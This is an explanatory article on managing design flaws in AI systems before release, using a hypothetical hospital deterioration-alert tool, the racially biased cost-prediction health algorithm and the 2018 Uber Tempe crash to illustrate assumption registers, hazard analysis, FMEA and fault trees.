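# Managing the risk of design flaws in AI systems before release: assumptions, testing and the decision to deploy

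## What a design flaw is and why ordinary tests can miss it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a design flaw when its makers design it to do the wrong thing, or to do the right thing in a way that fails under some of the conditions it will meet. The failure recurs whenever those conditions do. Developers who look for such flaws before release borrow from two traditions. Safety engineers, who learned their trade on aircraft, chemical plants and cars, study how a system could hurt somebody. Machine-learning researchers, who build software that learns from examples, mostly measure how often the software is right on examples it has not seen before, but a system can be right on nearly all of these and still be unsafe.

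A crash in Florida on 7 May 2016 is a clear example of a design flaw. A Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the US accident investigators' finding that the control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". That finding implies that the car would have failed to brake again the next time a truck crossed in the same way. The investigators also criticised the design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

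A hypothetical company builds a tool that alerts nurses to patients who are likely to deteriorate. The company trained the tool on records from two hospitals and plans to install it in ten.

### Fault, error, failure, hazard and risk

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a standard vocabulary for what goes wrong in computer systems. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until something activates it.

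Suppose the tool's designers decided that the software should treat a missing blood result as normal. At the two original hospitals, the laboratories report results quickly and the rule does no harm, so the fault is dormant. At a third hospital, where the laboratory is slow at night, the rule produces an error (a risk score that is too low) and then a failure (no alert for a patient who is getting worse). Avižienis and colleagues would count this as a failure even if the rule were in the written specification and the program followed it exactly, because their definition includes cases where the specification inadequately described the system's function.

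Other fields use the same words differently. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) points out that one IEEE glossary uses "error" for what this scheme calls a "fault". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which an error may also be a human mistake, and a fault is the result of that mistake in the software.

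A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, where the system includes the ward as well as the software. In the example, the hazard is that nurses rely on the absence of an alert while a patient deteriorates. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety whose work Dobbe applies to AI, holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, the alert tool could compute every score exactly as specified and still leave the hazard in place, while a tool that crashed every week might harm nobody if nurses knew about the crashes and kept up their rounds.

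### Random and systematic failures

Some failures happen at random, as when a part wears out, and others happen because the design is wrong. John Brazendale of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in the ILO Encyclopaedia (1998) that duplicating a unit protects against the first kind but not the second. If each of two independent units fails on one demand in a hundred, they fail together on about one in ten thousand. But if both contain the same specification mistake, they fail together every time the triggering condition arises, so the second unit gives no protection against it. Brazendale adds that having another team build the second unit with different technology may not help much, since most mistakes in software-based systems seem to be in the specification, which both teams work from.

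Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. The car industry's safety standard, which Khlaaf quotes, describes a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove. Language models' failures are systematic too, even though the models usually pick their words partly by chance. If a model gets a request wrong on one try in fifty, an identical copy will get it wrong just as often, so replacing the model with a copy does not fix the failure.

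Some evidence from industrial control systems suggests that many failures start with mistakes in specification and design. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade report on HSE's booklet *Out of control* (2003), gives the primary causes of the booklet's 34 incidents. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%, the largest share, and testing a system against its specification cannot reveal this kind of mistake. Design and implementation accounted for another 15%, and changes made after commissioning for 20%. The incidents predate 1995 and do not involve machine learning, and 34 cases in an awareness-raising booklet are not a sample of all failures.

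### Verification and validation

Engineers therefore use verification to check whether a product meets its specification, and validation to check whether it suits its users and setting. In *Product Validation*, a chapter of its engineering guidance, NASA writes that verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation shows that "the right product was done". NASA wants validation to take place in the intended environment, where possible with the people who will operate the product, and warns that some systems pass verification and then fail validation. To prevent this, it recommends writing a detailed account of how people will use the system early, before the design becomes hard to change.

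"Validation" means different things in different fields. In machine learning, a validation set is usually a batch of data for tuning a model during development. In medical research, external validation means testing a finished model on patients from somewhere else. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), a review of intensive-care warning models, required those patients to come from a geographically distinct hospital. Validation in NASA's sense is broader than either, because it also covers the nurses, their training and the working environment.

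### What a held-out test measures

The developers collect old records in which the outcome is known, choose a type of model with many adjustable values, and run a training program that shifts those values until the model's predictions fit the outcomes. Nobody writes a rule for how fast a heart must beat before the tool raises an alert. As Khlaaf puts it, the design determines how such a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers can therefore learn much less from inspecting the code than they could with ordinary software, and the developers have to run the model to find out how it behaves.

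They cannot sensibly run it on the records it learned from, because a model can memorise those. So they set some records aside before training and test on them afterwards. This is the held-out test, and its appeal is that it needs no theory of how the model works. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) gives the mathematical reason, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. If the *m* test cases are independent draws from the population in which the model will work, then for an error rate between 0 and 1

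P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2*m*ε²)

whatever the model and however the developers trained it. With 1,000 test cases, the measured error rate lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% confidence.

The two-hospital records are a sample from the population of those two hospitals. At a third hospital, the test result can differ from the model's true error both because of chance in which records were sampled and because the model's error differs between the old population and the new one. A larger test set reduces only the effect of chance.

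*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how, when training and test data come from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training, including accidental ones, also holds in the test data. For example, doctors at the two hospitals might order a lactate test only when a patient worries them. The model would learn to treat the order itself as a danger sign, and this would improve its score on the held-out records because the same doctors produced them. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone, the order would not indicate danger.

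Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built and tested a system and those it encounters in use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. That request is hard to interpret for a general-purpose language model. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess such a model's risk across every possible application, and that someone must first state the conditions under which it is supposed to work, called its operational design domain.

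### The hospital tool in numbers

In the held-out records used to test the hypothetical tool, 5% of patients deteriorate. The tool catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 who deteriorate, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 who stay stable. A nurse who answers an alert therefore finds a deteriorating patient about three times in ten.

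The figures are realistic enough. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate and that even the better warning scores raise many false alarms. They also leave a good deal unknown:

- The patients and records at the other hospitals may differ from those at the original two.
- The alerts may come too late for anyone to act on them.
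- Nurses may stop responding when seven alerts in ten are false.
- The ten missed patients may have an illness, an age group or a ward in common.
- Live data may arrive later, or with more gaps, than the tidy archive suggests.
- Patients may do no better with the tool than without it.

Researchers have measured the first of these many times, and the results vary widely. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), intensive-care models predicted deaths well on data from the source they were trained on, with AUROC scores of 0.842 to 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Scores fell when the researchers tested models on data from other sources, by as much as 0.21 for a model that predicted acute kidney injury. Training on several sources reduced the drop, but the resulting models often overestimated patients' risk.

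*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found lower performance on external data in all six studies it reviewed. One classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. When developers tested another classifier on older trauma patients, it still detected about 85% of positive cases, but the share of negative cases it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%, a fivefold rise in the false-alarm rate from 6% to 30%. If the hospital tool's false-alert rate rose to 30% at a new site, false alerts would increase from 95 to 285 per 1,000 patients, with the number of patients caught unchanged.

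A shift can also leave a model's ranking of patients nearly intact but make its cut-off unsuitable. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a pneumonia classifier trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou dropped from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. The classifier still ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.949, and caught 99.4% of the pneumonias, but it labelled about two in five normal images as diseased. A skin-cancer model in the same paper made the more dangerous error of missing cancers. The share of melanomas it detected fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%.

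Models do not always perform worse at new sites. In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test* (2026), models trained on data from eight hospitals did slightly better at two others than in their internal tests, perhaps partly because eight hospitals offer more variety than two. The study also used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so its results are of little use for predicting false alarms on a ward where one patient in twenty deteriorates. The safest conclusion from all these studies is that developers cannot tell from a held-out score whether a model will do better or worse at a new site.

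Many developers never find out whether their model works on data from other sources. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), only 18.8% of the studies tested on external data. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes better practice. Its score for predicting patient deterioration was built on records from seven hospitals and then checked at 21, partly on patients admitted after the development data ended.

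### Where flaws enter

Distribution shift is one of many causes of AI failures. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) collects 24 root causes from the literature and tags each with the project stages at which it matters. The paper calls these causes "AI hazards", but in the sense used above, they are things that lead to hazards. The table lists each cause under the earliest stage in its tag, with an example from the hospital tool.

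| Stage | Causes | Examples from the list | In the hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 7 | Poorly specified operating conditions; badly planned performance requirements | The specification sets a target for accuracy and no limit on alerts per nurse |
| Data collection and preparation | 9 | Wrong labels; unrepresentative data | "Deteriorated" means "moved to intensive care", so patients who waited for a bed count as well |
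| Modelling | 5 | Overfitting; unreliability in rare cases | A patient with a rare illness gets a confident, wrong score |
| Evaluation and deployment | 1 | Operational data unlike the test set | Blood results arrive hours later than the archive implied |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 2 | Drift in the inputs; drift in what the inputs mean | A new treatment changes which patients get worse |

Sixteen of the 24 flaws can enter before anyone trains a model. Schnitzer and colleagues call ten of them procedural, such as a poor choice of data source. No metric exists for these, so the proposed check is that the developer writes down the reasons for a decision and a second person reviews them. A held-out test doesn't help with these flaws and can even conceal one, since a wrong label in the training records is usually wrong in the test records too, and the test then counts the model's repeated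 mistake as correct.

The list is only a prompt for thinking. The number of entries does not show how often each cause occurs, and the selection leans towards neural networks. The method was demonstrated on a system for detecting electrical faults in power grids, in about four hours of interviews in which the researchers simulated using it. They did not measure whether it prevented any failures. Lists also differ in what they leave out. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) derives 40 sources of risk from the European Union's AI Act. These include unrepresentative data but do not explicitly include distribution shift.

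Because so many flaws are present before the first test, the work has to start before then too. The company behind the hospital tool would first list what must be true of the ten hospitals for the tool to work, including the speed of their laboratories. It would then work out how a patient could be harmed if one of those assumptions were false, and choose tests for those cases. Next, it would run a trial on live wards, and only then decide whether to release the tool.

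## Finding and recording the assumptions behind a design

The hospital tool is safe only if certain things are true of its data, its users, the wards and the software around it. The specification states some of these assumptions, and anyone who reads it can question them. The rest stay hidden until somebody looks for them. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, a study of ordinary software requirements, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

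A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) contains everything that a competent software architect would have to take as true to build R correctly, E(R) contains the part that R states, and the backslash means "leaving out". One of their sample requirements is that nurses can update a patient's status in real time. It does not state how many seconds "real time" allows, or what happens when the ward's network is down. In a collection of 312 requirements, annotators marked 847 hidden assumptions, nearly three for each.

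A list of assumptions is more useful if it also records what depends on each one. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) treats an assumption as a premise that supports a conclusion. "The data are representative" is hard to check on its own. The company can more easily check whether patients at the eight new hospitals resemble those at the original two closely enough for the tool to keep catching 80% of patients who deteriorate. Writing down the conclusion also shows what the company would lose if the premise were false.

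### Five kinds of assumption

Assumptions can concern the quantity predicted, the data and labels, the conditions of use, the people who use or supervise the system, or other software it depends on. Sorting them by subject helps identify whom to ask about each, since a statistician, a night nurse and a network engineer know different things.

The company wants to find patients who are getting worse, but it trained its model to predict transfers to intensive care, so it assumes that transfers are a good measure of which patients are getting worse. It assumes that staff at the two original hospitals recorded vital signs in the same way, and that laboratories elsewhere return results as quickly. It also assumes that nurses will act on an alert, and that each hospital's record system will send results in the units the model expects. A company that builds a language model to answer patients' messages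 makes similar assumptions. If it trains the model on reviewers' ratings, for instance, it assumes that the answers reviewers prefer are accurate.

As with wrong labels, a held-out test is little help in finding a badly chosen target. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the extreme example of using visible traits such as skin tone to infer personality. Asking why a person's appearance should indicate their character makes the category error obvious.

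### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this type, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

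The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. This design assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care and that future cost is a good measure of need.

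The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But it measured health poorly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system.

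Testing the algorithm's predicted costs against actual costs in held-out data would have revealed little wrong. The industry's evaluation would not have helped either, because the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

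| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performed best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and all three performed reasonably well on the other outcomes. A developer who looked only at overall performance could have defended any of them, yet the share of Black patients in the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

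The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A more widely quoted figure from the paper, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the cut-off, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

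Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, while random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. A developer who accepted a flawed score because they expected doctors to correct it would have made another false assumption.

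### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

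| Seconds before impact | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle | The sensors will recognise a person on foot |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and each switch discarded the record of her movement | An object keeps one classification for long enough to show where it is going |
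| 1.5 | The system classified her as "other", predicted that she would stay still and planned to steer around her | An unidentified object does not move |
| 1.2 | The system predicted a collision and held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator | The operator has seen the danger and will take over |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent the crash | Hard braking is worthwhile only if it prevents a crash |
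| 0.02 | The operator began to steer | The operator watches the road throughout |

These rested on an assumption about where people cross. The designers predicted paths by giving each type of object a typical goal. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would follow the lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. To predict that such a person would cross, the system had to classify them as a pedestrian and track them continuously, and it never classified the woman as one.

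Uber's training staff and operators knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, but the design did not take this into account. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they also met jaywalkers on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

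The assumption that the operator would pay attention mattered even more. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A television show was streaming on the phone, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it.

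Uber had good reason to doubt this assumption before the crash. Decades of research on automation had shown that people are poor at watching for rare failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Yet it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars, and in the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

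Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo ran simulations that assumed the sensors worked ideally. In these, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

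Uber delayed the brakes to reduce false alarms, disabled Volvo's system to prevent interference, and used one operator so that it could put more cars on the road. But all three decisions relied on the operator to notice a danger in time. If Uber had written "the operator is watching the road" beside each decision, its engineers could have seen how much depended on an assumption that the company's disciplinary records contradicted.

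After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay, restored Volvo's braking and returned to two operators. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

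### Stating where the system is meant to work

An operational design domain turns assumptions about the conditions of use into explicit limits. Uber limited its tests in the Tempe area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at no more than 45 mph, without heavy rain or snow. It set no limits on lighting. The software prevented operators from starting the system off the map, but operators had to judge the weather themselves. The fatal crash happened inside this domain, on a dry road, at a permitted speed. The precise limits on roads and weather did not help because they did not cover how people on those roads might behave.

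Khlaaf proposed a broader scheme in March 2023 for AI systems in general, with five categories. A team chooses one application and works through every category, including those in which it sees no risk. It then combines the entries into scenarios and asks what could go wrong in each. For the hospital tool, the entries might begin like this:

- **Application:** warning of deterioration on general adult wards at ten named hospitals. Using the score to decide which patients can go home would be a different application and would need its own assessment.
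- **Users and other people involved:** nurses who receive alerts, doctors whom they call, patients, and the staff who maintain the tool. The team must also state what it expects a human supervisor to do, since a person who corrects mistakes has a different job from one who is there to be accountable.
- **Vector:** the routes by which harm could arise or spread, such as a faulty monitor, a late blood result or a confusing screen.
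- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, race and others that might affect either the data or the care a patient receives.
- **Assets:** the data, equipment, money and staff time that a failure could damage or use up.

Khlaaf's categories would have prompted questions about race in the health programme and about the operator's role at Uber, though teams could still have answered them badly. Khlaaf's paper proposes the scheme but does not measure whether teams that use it find more problems. Poor specification of the domain comes first in the earlier list of root causes by Schnitzer and colleagues. They class it as a problem of the whole application, so developers need experts from the field to help fix it. At the hospital, those experts would include people who know how the wards run at night.

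### Deciding which assumptions matter most

A thorough team may list hundreds of assumptions and have time to test only some. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to deal with a similar problem. As Dewar describes it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the method picks out assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan. A team using the method would:

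1. Write down the plan and the assumptions behind each part of it.
2. Mark the load-bearing assumptions.
3. Describe events that could make each of these false, and mark an assumption as vulnerable if any such event is plausible.
4. Choose a signpost for each vulnerable assumption, meaning an observable sign that it is starting to fail.
5. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

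The hospital tool treats a missing blood result as normal, so the assumption that results arrive quickly is load-bearing. This assumption is also vulnerable, since a hospital might cut its night laboratory staff. A rise in how long results take could serve as the signpost. As a shaping action, the company could agree a time limit with each laboratory. As a hedge, it could change the tool to display "no score" when a result is missing. The assumption that very low blood pressure can be dangerous is also load-bearing, but it is not vulnerable, because no plausible event would make it false.

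The method can fail if the team misjudges what is plausible. Uber's managers might have identified the operator's attentiveness as a load-bearing assumption and still decided that training and a phone ban made it safe to rely on.

### Imagining that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to make it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan they are expected to support. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he describes a meeting held after the team has learned the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has a full list, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. At the company, the leader might say, "It is a year from now, and three hospitals have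 switched the tool off after a patient died. Why?"

*Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, reports experiments in which people explained events that were set in the past or the future and were either certain or uncertain. Placing an event in the past made little difference. Treating it as certain led people to give longer explanations, with a larger share of specific episodes. Klein's article cites this research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the experiments measured the amount and type of explanation and did not establish that the reasons correctly predicted real failures.

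Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later compared the pre-mortem with other techniques in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other techniques did, including a general critique and a list of drawbacks. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, but it does not prove that they found the right faults. The evidence supports using a pre-mortem as an easy source of ideas for the register, but each idea still needs checking.

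### Writing an assumption register

The register lists the results in one place, with a person assigned to each. The four rows below are for the hospital tool. Their limits are invented, and the company would have to justify them. Each row gives an assumption and the conclusion that depends on it.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Owner | Test | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care is a fair stand-in for deterioration, so the model learns to find the right patients | None; the developers used it because the records contained it | Lead doctor | Two doctors review 200 patients' notes at each hospital without seeing the score or the transfer record | At any hospital, more than 10% of the patients they judge to have deteriorated were never transferred |
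| Blood results arrive within two hours, so a missing result seldom hides a sick patient | Time stamps from the original two hospitals | Data engineer | Measure delays at all ten hospitals for a month, by hour of day | More than 5% of results arrive late on any shift |
| Nurses check a patient within 15 minutes of an alert, so an early warning leads to early care | Nurses' opinions in three interviews | Head of nursing | Record response times in a trial on live wards | Nurses check fewer than 90% of flagged patients in time, or response times rise from month to month |
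| Each record system sends results in the expected units, so the scores mean the same everywhere | The supplier's manual | Integration engineer | Send known results through each hospital's connection and compare the output | The average or the share of missing values jumps, especially after a software update |

The column of existing evidence shows that the company knows more about some assumptions than others. It has measured laboratory delays at two hospitals, but its only support for the model's target is that the records are convenient to use. An owner needs enough authority to act, so the head of nursing is a better choice for the third row than a junior programmer. The last column remains useful after release, because an assumption that is true at release may be false a year later. The company can also turn some rows into conditions for release.

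Few AI teams seem to work this way. Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build, manage or study machine-learning systems. Almost all said they start projects with less information than they would like and discover assumptions as they go. Many looked for a faulty assumption only after a surprising result. One technical lead described going back to question the data when a model performed better than expected. Waiting for a surprise can catch some errors, but it would probably have missed the one in the health programme, where the cost predictions looked as good as people expected.

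A couple of interviewees said that teams sometimes use "assumptions trackers". According to one, each entry has a simple description, a loose link to a goal and the name of the person responsible, but seldom includes the reason the team needs the assumption. The researchers recruited volunteers from online communities, mostly in richer countries, so the interviews are not evidence of how common these habits are. The study also did not test whether keeping a tracker prevents failures. Practice may be little better in fields with stricter rules. The safety standard IEC 61508 requires engineers to document their assumptions, but Singh and colleagues note industry reports that companies do not always comply.

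### Assumptions that nobody on the team has thought of

An objection to all these methods is that a team cannot list assumptions it has not thought of. A long register may even mislead managers into thinking that the team has covered everything.

The objection holds for assumptions that nobody anywhere has questioned, but in both cases above someone already knew of the problem. Uber's operators had encountered pedestrians away from crosswalks. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients with the same needs. The designers could have learned of both problems by asking the right people or reading work from outside their field.

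Outsiders are more likely to question a choice that a whole industry takes for granted. The researchers who studied the health algorithm had no contact with its manufacturer before they finished their analysis. But unlike most outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and records of what later happened to the patients. A reviewer with only an accuracy figure could not have found the flaw.

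The people a system will affect can describe conditions that never appear in the data. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend developing predictive algorithms with them. They describe how the statistician Kristian Lum invited people affected by bail and detention algorithms to speak at academic conferences, which led to closer collaboration with researchers. For the hospital tool, the company might ask patients who deteriorated without anyone noticing, their relatives, and nurses who work nights. Kusner and Loftus do not measure how many flaws such conversations find. When developers know about a factor but cannot measure it, such as access to health care, Kusner and Loftus also suggest stating how it might affect the results, then checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions about the strength of that effect.

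Past incidents can also help reveal assumptions, though a company's own records may be too narrow. Before the fatal crash, Uber had logged 37 crashes and other incidents with its cars in self-driving mode. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car had never hit a pedestrian. The Florida crash of 2016 was a more useful warning, although it involved another company's car. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes. Uber's designers could have learned from that finding that a supervising driver may not be watching.

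Software can also suggest assumptions. Singh and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes hidden assumptions and possible clarifications, and a human analyst accepts or edits them. About 81% of its proposals were correct, and it found about 78% of the assumptions it should have found. These figures come from general software requirements, and the 312 requirements that the team released are synthetic. The system's six categories, such as performance and security, do not include the choice of what a model should predict. The score also leaves out any assumption that the human judges missed. A company could reasonably use such a tool to add rows to a register, but not to decide that the register is complete.

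Analysts can use methods such as HAZOP and STPA to look for ways the system could cause harm, even if nobody has yet named the assumption involved. Some safeguards also work even when nobody foresaw the exact failure. Volvo's emergency braking did not depend on Uber's predictions about where pedestrians would cross, so it could have protected the woman in Tempe even if nobody at Uber had thought about jaywalking.

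## Working out how the system could cause harm

In a hazard analysis, a team methodically searches the system for ways it could cause harm, including ones that the team's assumption register doesn't suggest. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and works forward to the effects of each one failing. A fault tree starts with one harm and works back to its causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team applies a fixed list of words, such as "no" and "late", to everything that flows through the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines who or what controls the system, and how their decisions could cause harm even if nothing has broken.

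### Failure modes and effects analysis

An FMEA needs a list of functions or steps and people who know how each one works. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study that introduced AI practitioners to safety engineering, sets out the procedure. For each function, the team:

1. Names the ways it could go wrong, called failure modes.
2. Describes the effect of each and scores its severity from 1 to 10.
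3. Identifies the cause and scores how often it is likely to occur, from 1 to 10.
4. Lists the checks that might catch the failure and scores detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means hardest to detect.
5. Multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.
6. Decides what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

The paper words the detection scale the other way round, which would push easily noticed failures up the list.

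One function of the hospital tool is to receive blood results. A failure mode is that a result does not arrive, the cause is a slow laboratory at night, and the effect is a risk score that is too low. The analysis gives the team a ranked table of failures and a list of actions.

Hospitals also apply FMEA to the work of their staff. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how a team from several professions maps each step of a treatment and predicts what could go wrong at each. It cites a report by American medical physicists that found radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow than from equipment or software. An FMEA of the hospital tool should therefore cover what nurses do with an alert as well as how the software produces it.

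### Why the scores can mislead

Suppose the team scores two failures. In the first, the tool attaches a patient's results to another patient's record, so a dying patient gets a low score. The team gives this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 2 for detection because an identity check catches nearly every case. In the second, each alert appears twice and wastes a nurse's time. The team gives this 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection.

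9 × 2 × 2 = 36

3 × 4 × 4 = 48

A team working from the top of the list would fix the duplicate alerts first.

This problem arises because the scores only put failures in order. A 9 is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad, and most people would consider a death far more than three times as bad as a wasted minute. A small change in one score can also change the ranking. If one person on the team gave the identity check a 3, the more serious failure would score 54 and move to the top. Very different failures can also tie, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A safer rule is to deal with every failure above a certain severity, whatever its priority number, and use the number only to order the rest.

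A risk matrix places each hazard in a grid of severity against likelihood, leaving out detection. Khlaaf adapts one from a US military standard, with four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five of frequency, from improbable to frequent. A single frequency level can cover a wide range of probabilities. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" covers one in a thousand to one in ten, so two equally severe hazards with probabilities of 0.2% and 9% would share a cell, although the second is 45 times as likely.

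The result also depends on how finely the team divides its hazards. A hazard with a probability of 0.5% counts as occasional. If the team splits it into ten equal hazards, one for each hospital, each has a probability of 0.05% and falls into a lower band, even though the total risk to patients is the same.

Both methods require an estimate of likelihood, and Khlaaf says how to make one for AI hazards is an open problem. A research scientist interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said that people in the field often cannot tell whether a future risk is 10% or 90% likely. A team that cannot estimate likelihood can still rank hazards by severity and by how well its safeguards work.

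### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the team chooses one harm and lists the events that could directly cause it. It joins these events with an "and" if all of them are necessary and an "or" if any one is enough, then repeats the process for each event. The diagram shows which combinations of events lead to the harm. If the team can estimate a probability for each event, it can also estimate the probability of the harm.

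For the hospital tool, the harm might be that a patient deteriorates and nobody notices in time. This happens if the alert fails and the nurses' routine checks also miss the patient. The alert fails if the tool does not raise it or if no nurse acts on it. Let *a* be the chance that the tool misses a deteriorating patient, *b* the chance that nurses do not act on an alert, and *c* the chance that routine checks miss the patient. If these are independent, the probability of the harm is

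P = [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] × *c*

The tool misses 20% of deteriorating patients. If nurses fail to act on 10% of alerts and routine checks miss 30% of patients, P is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 0.3, or 8.4%.

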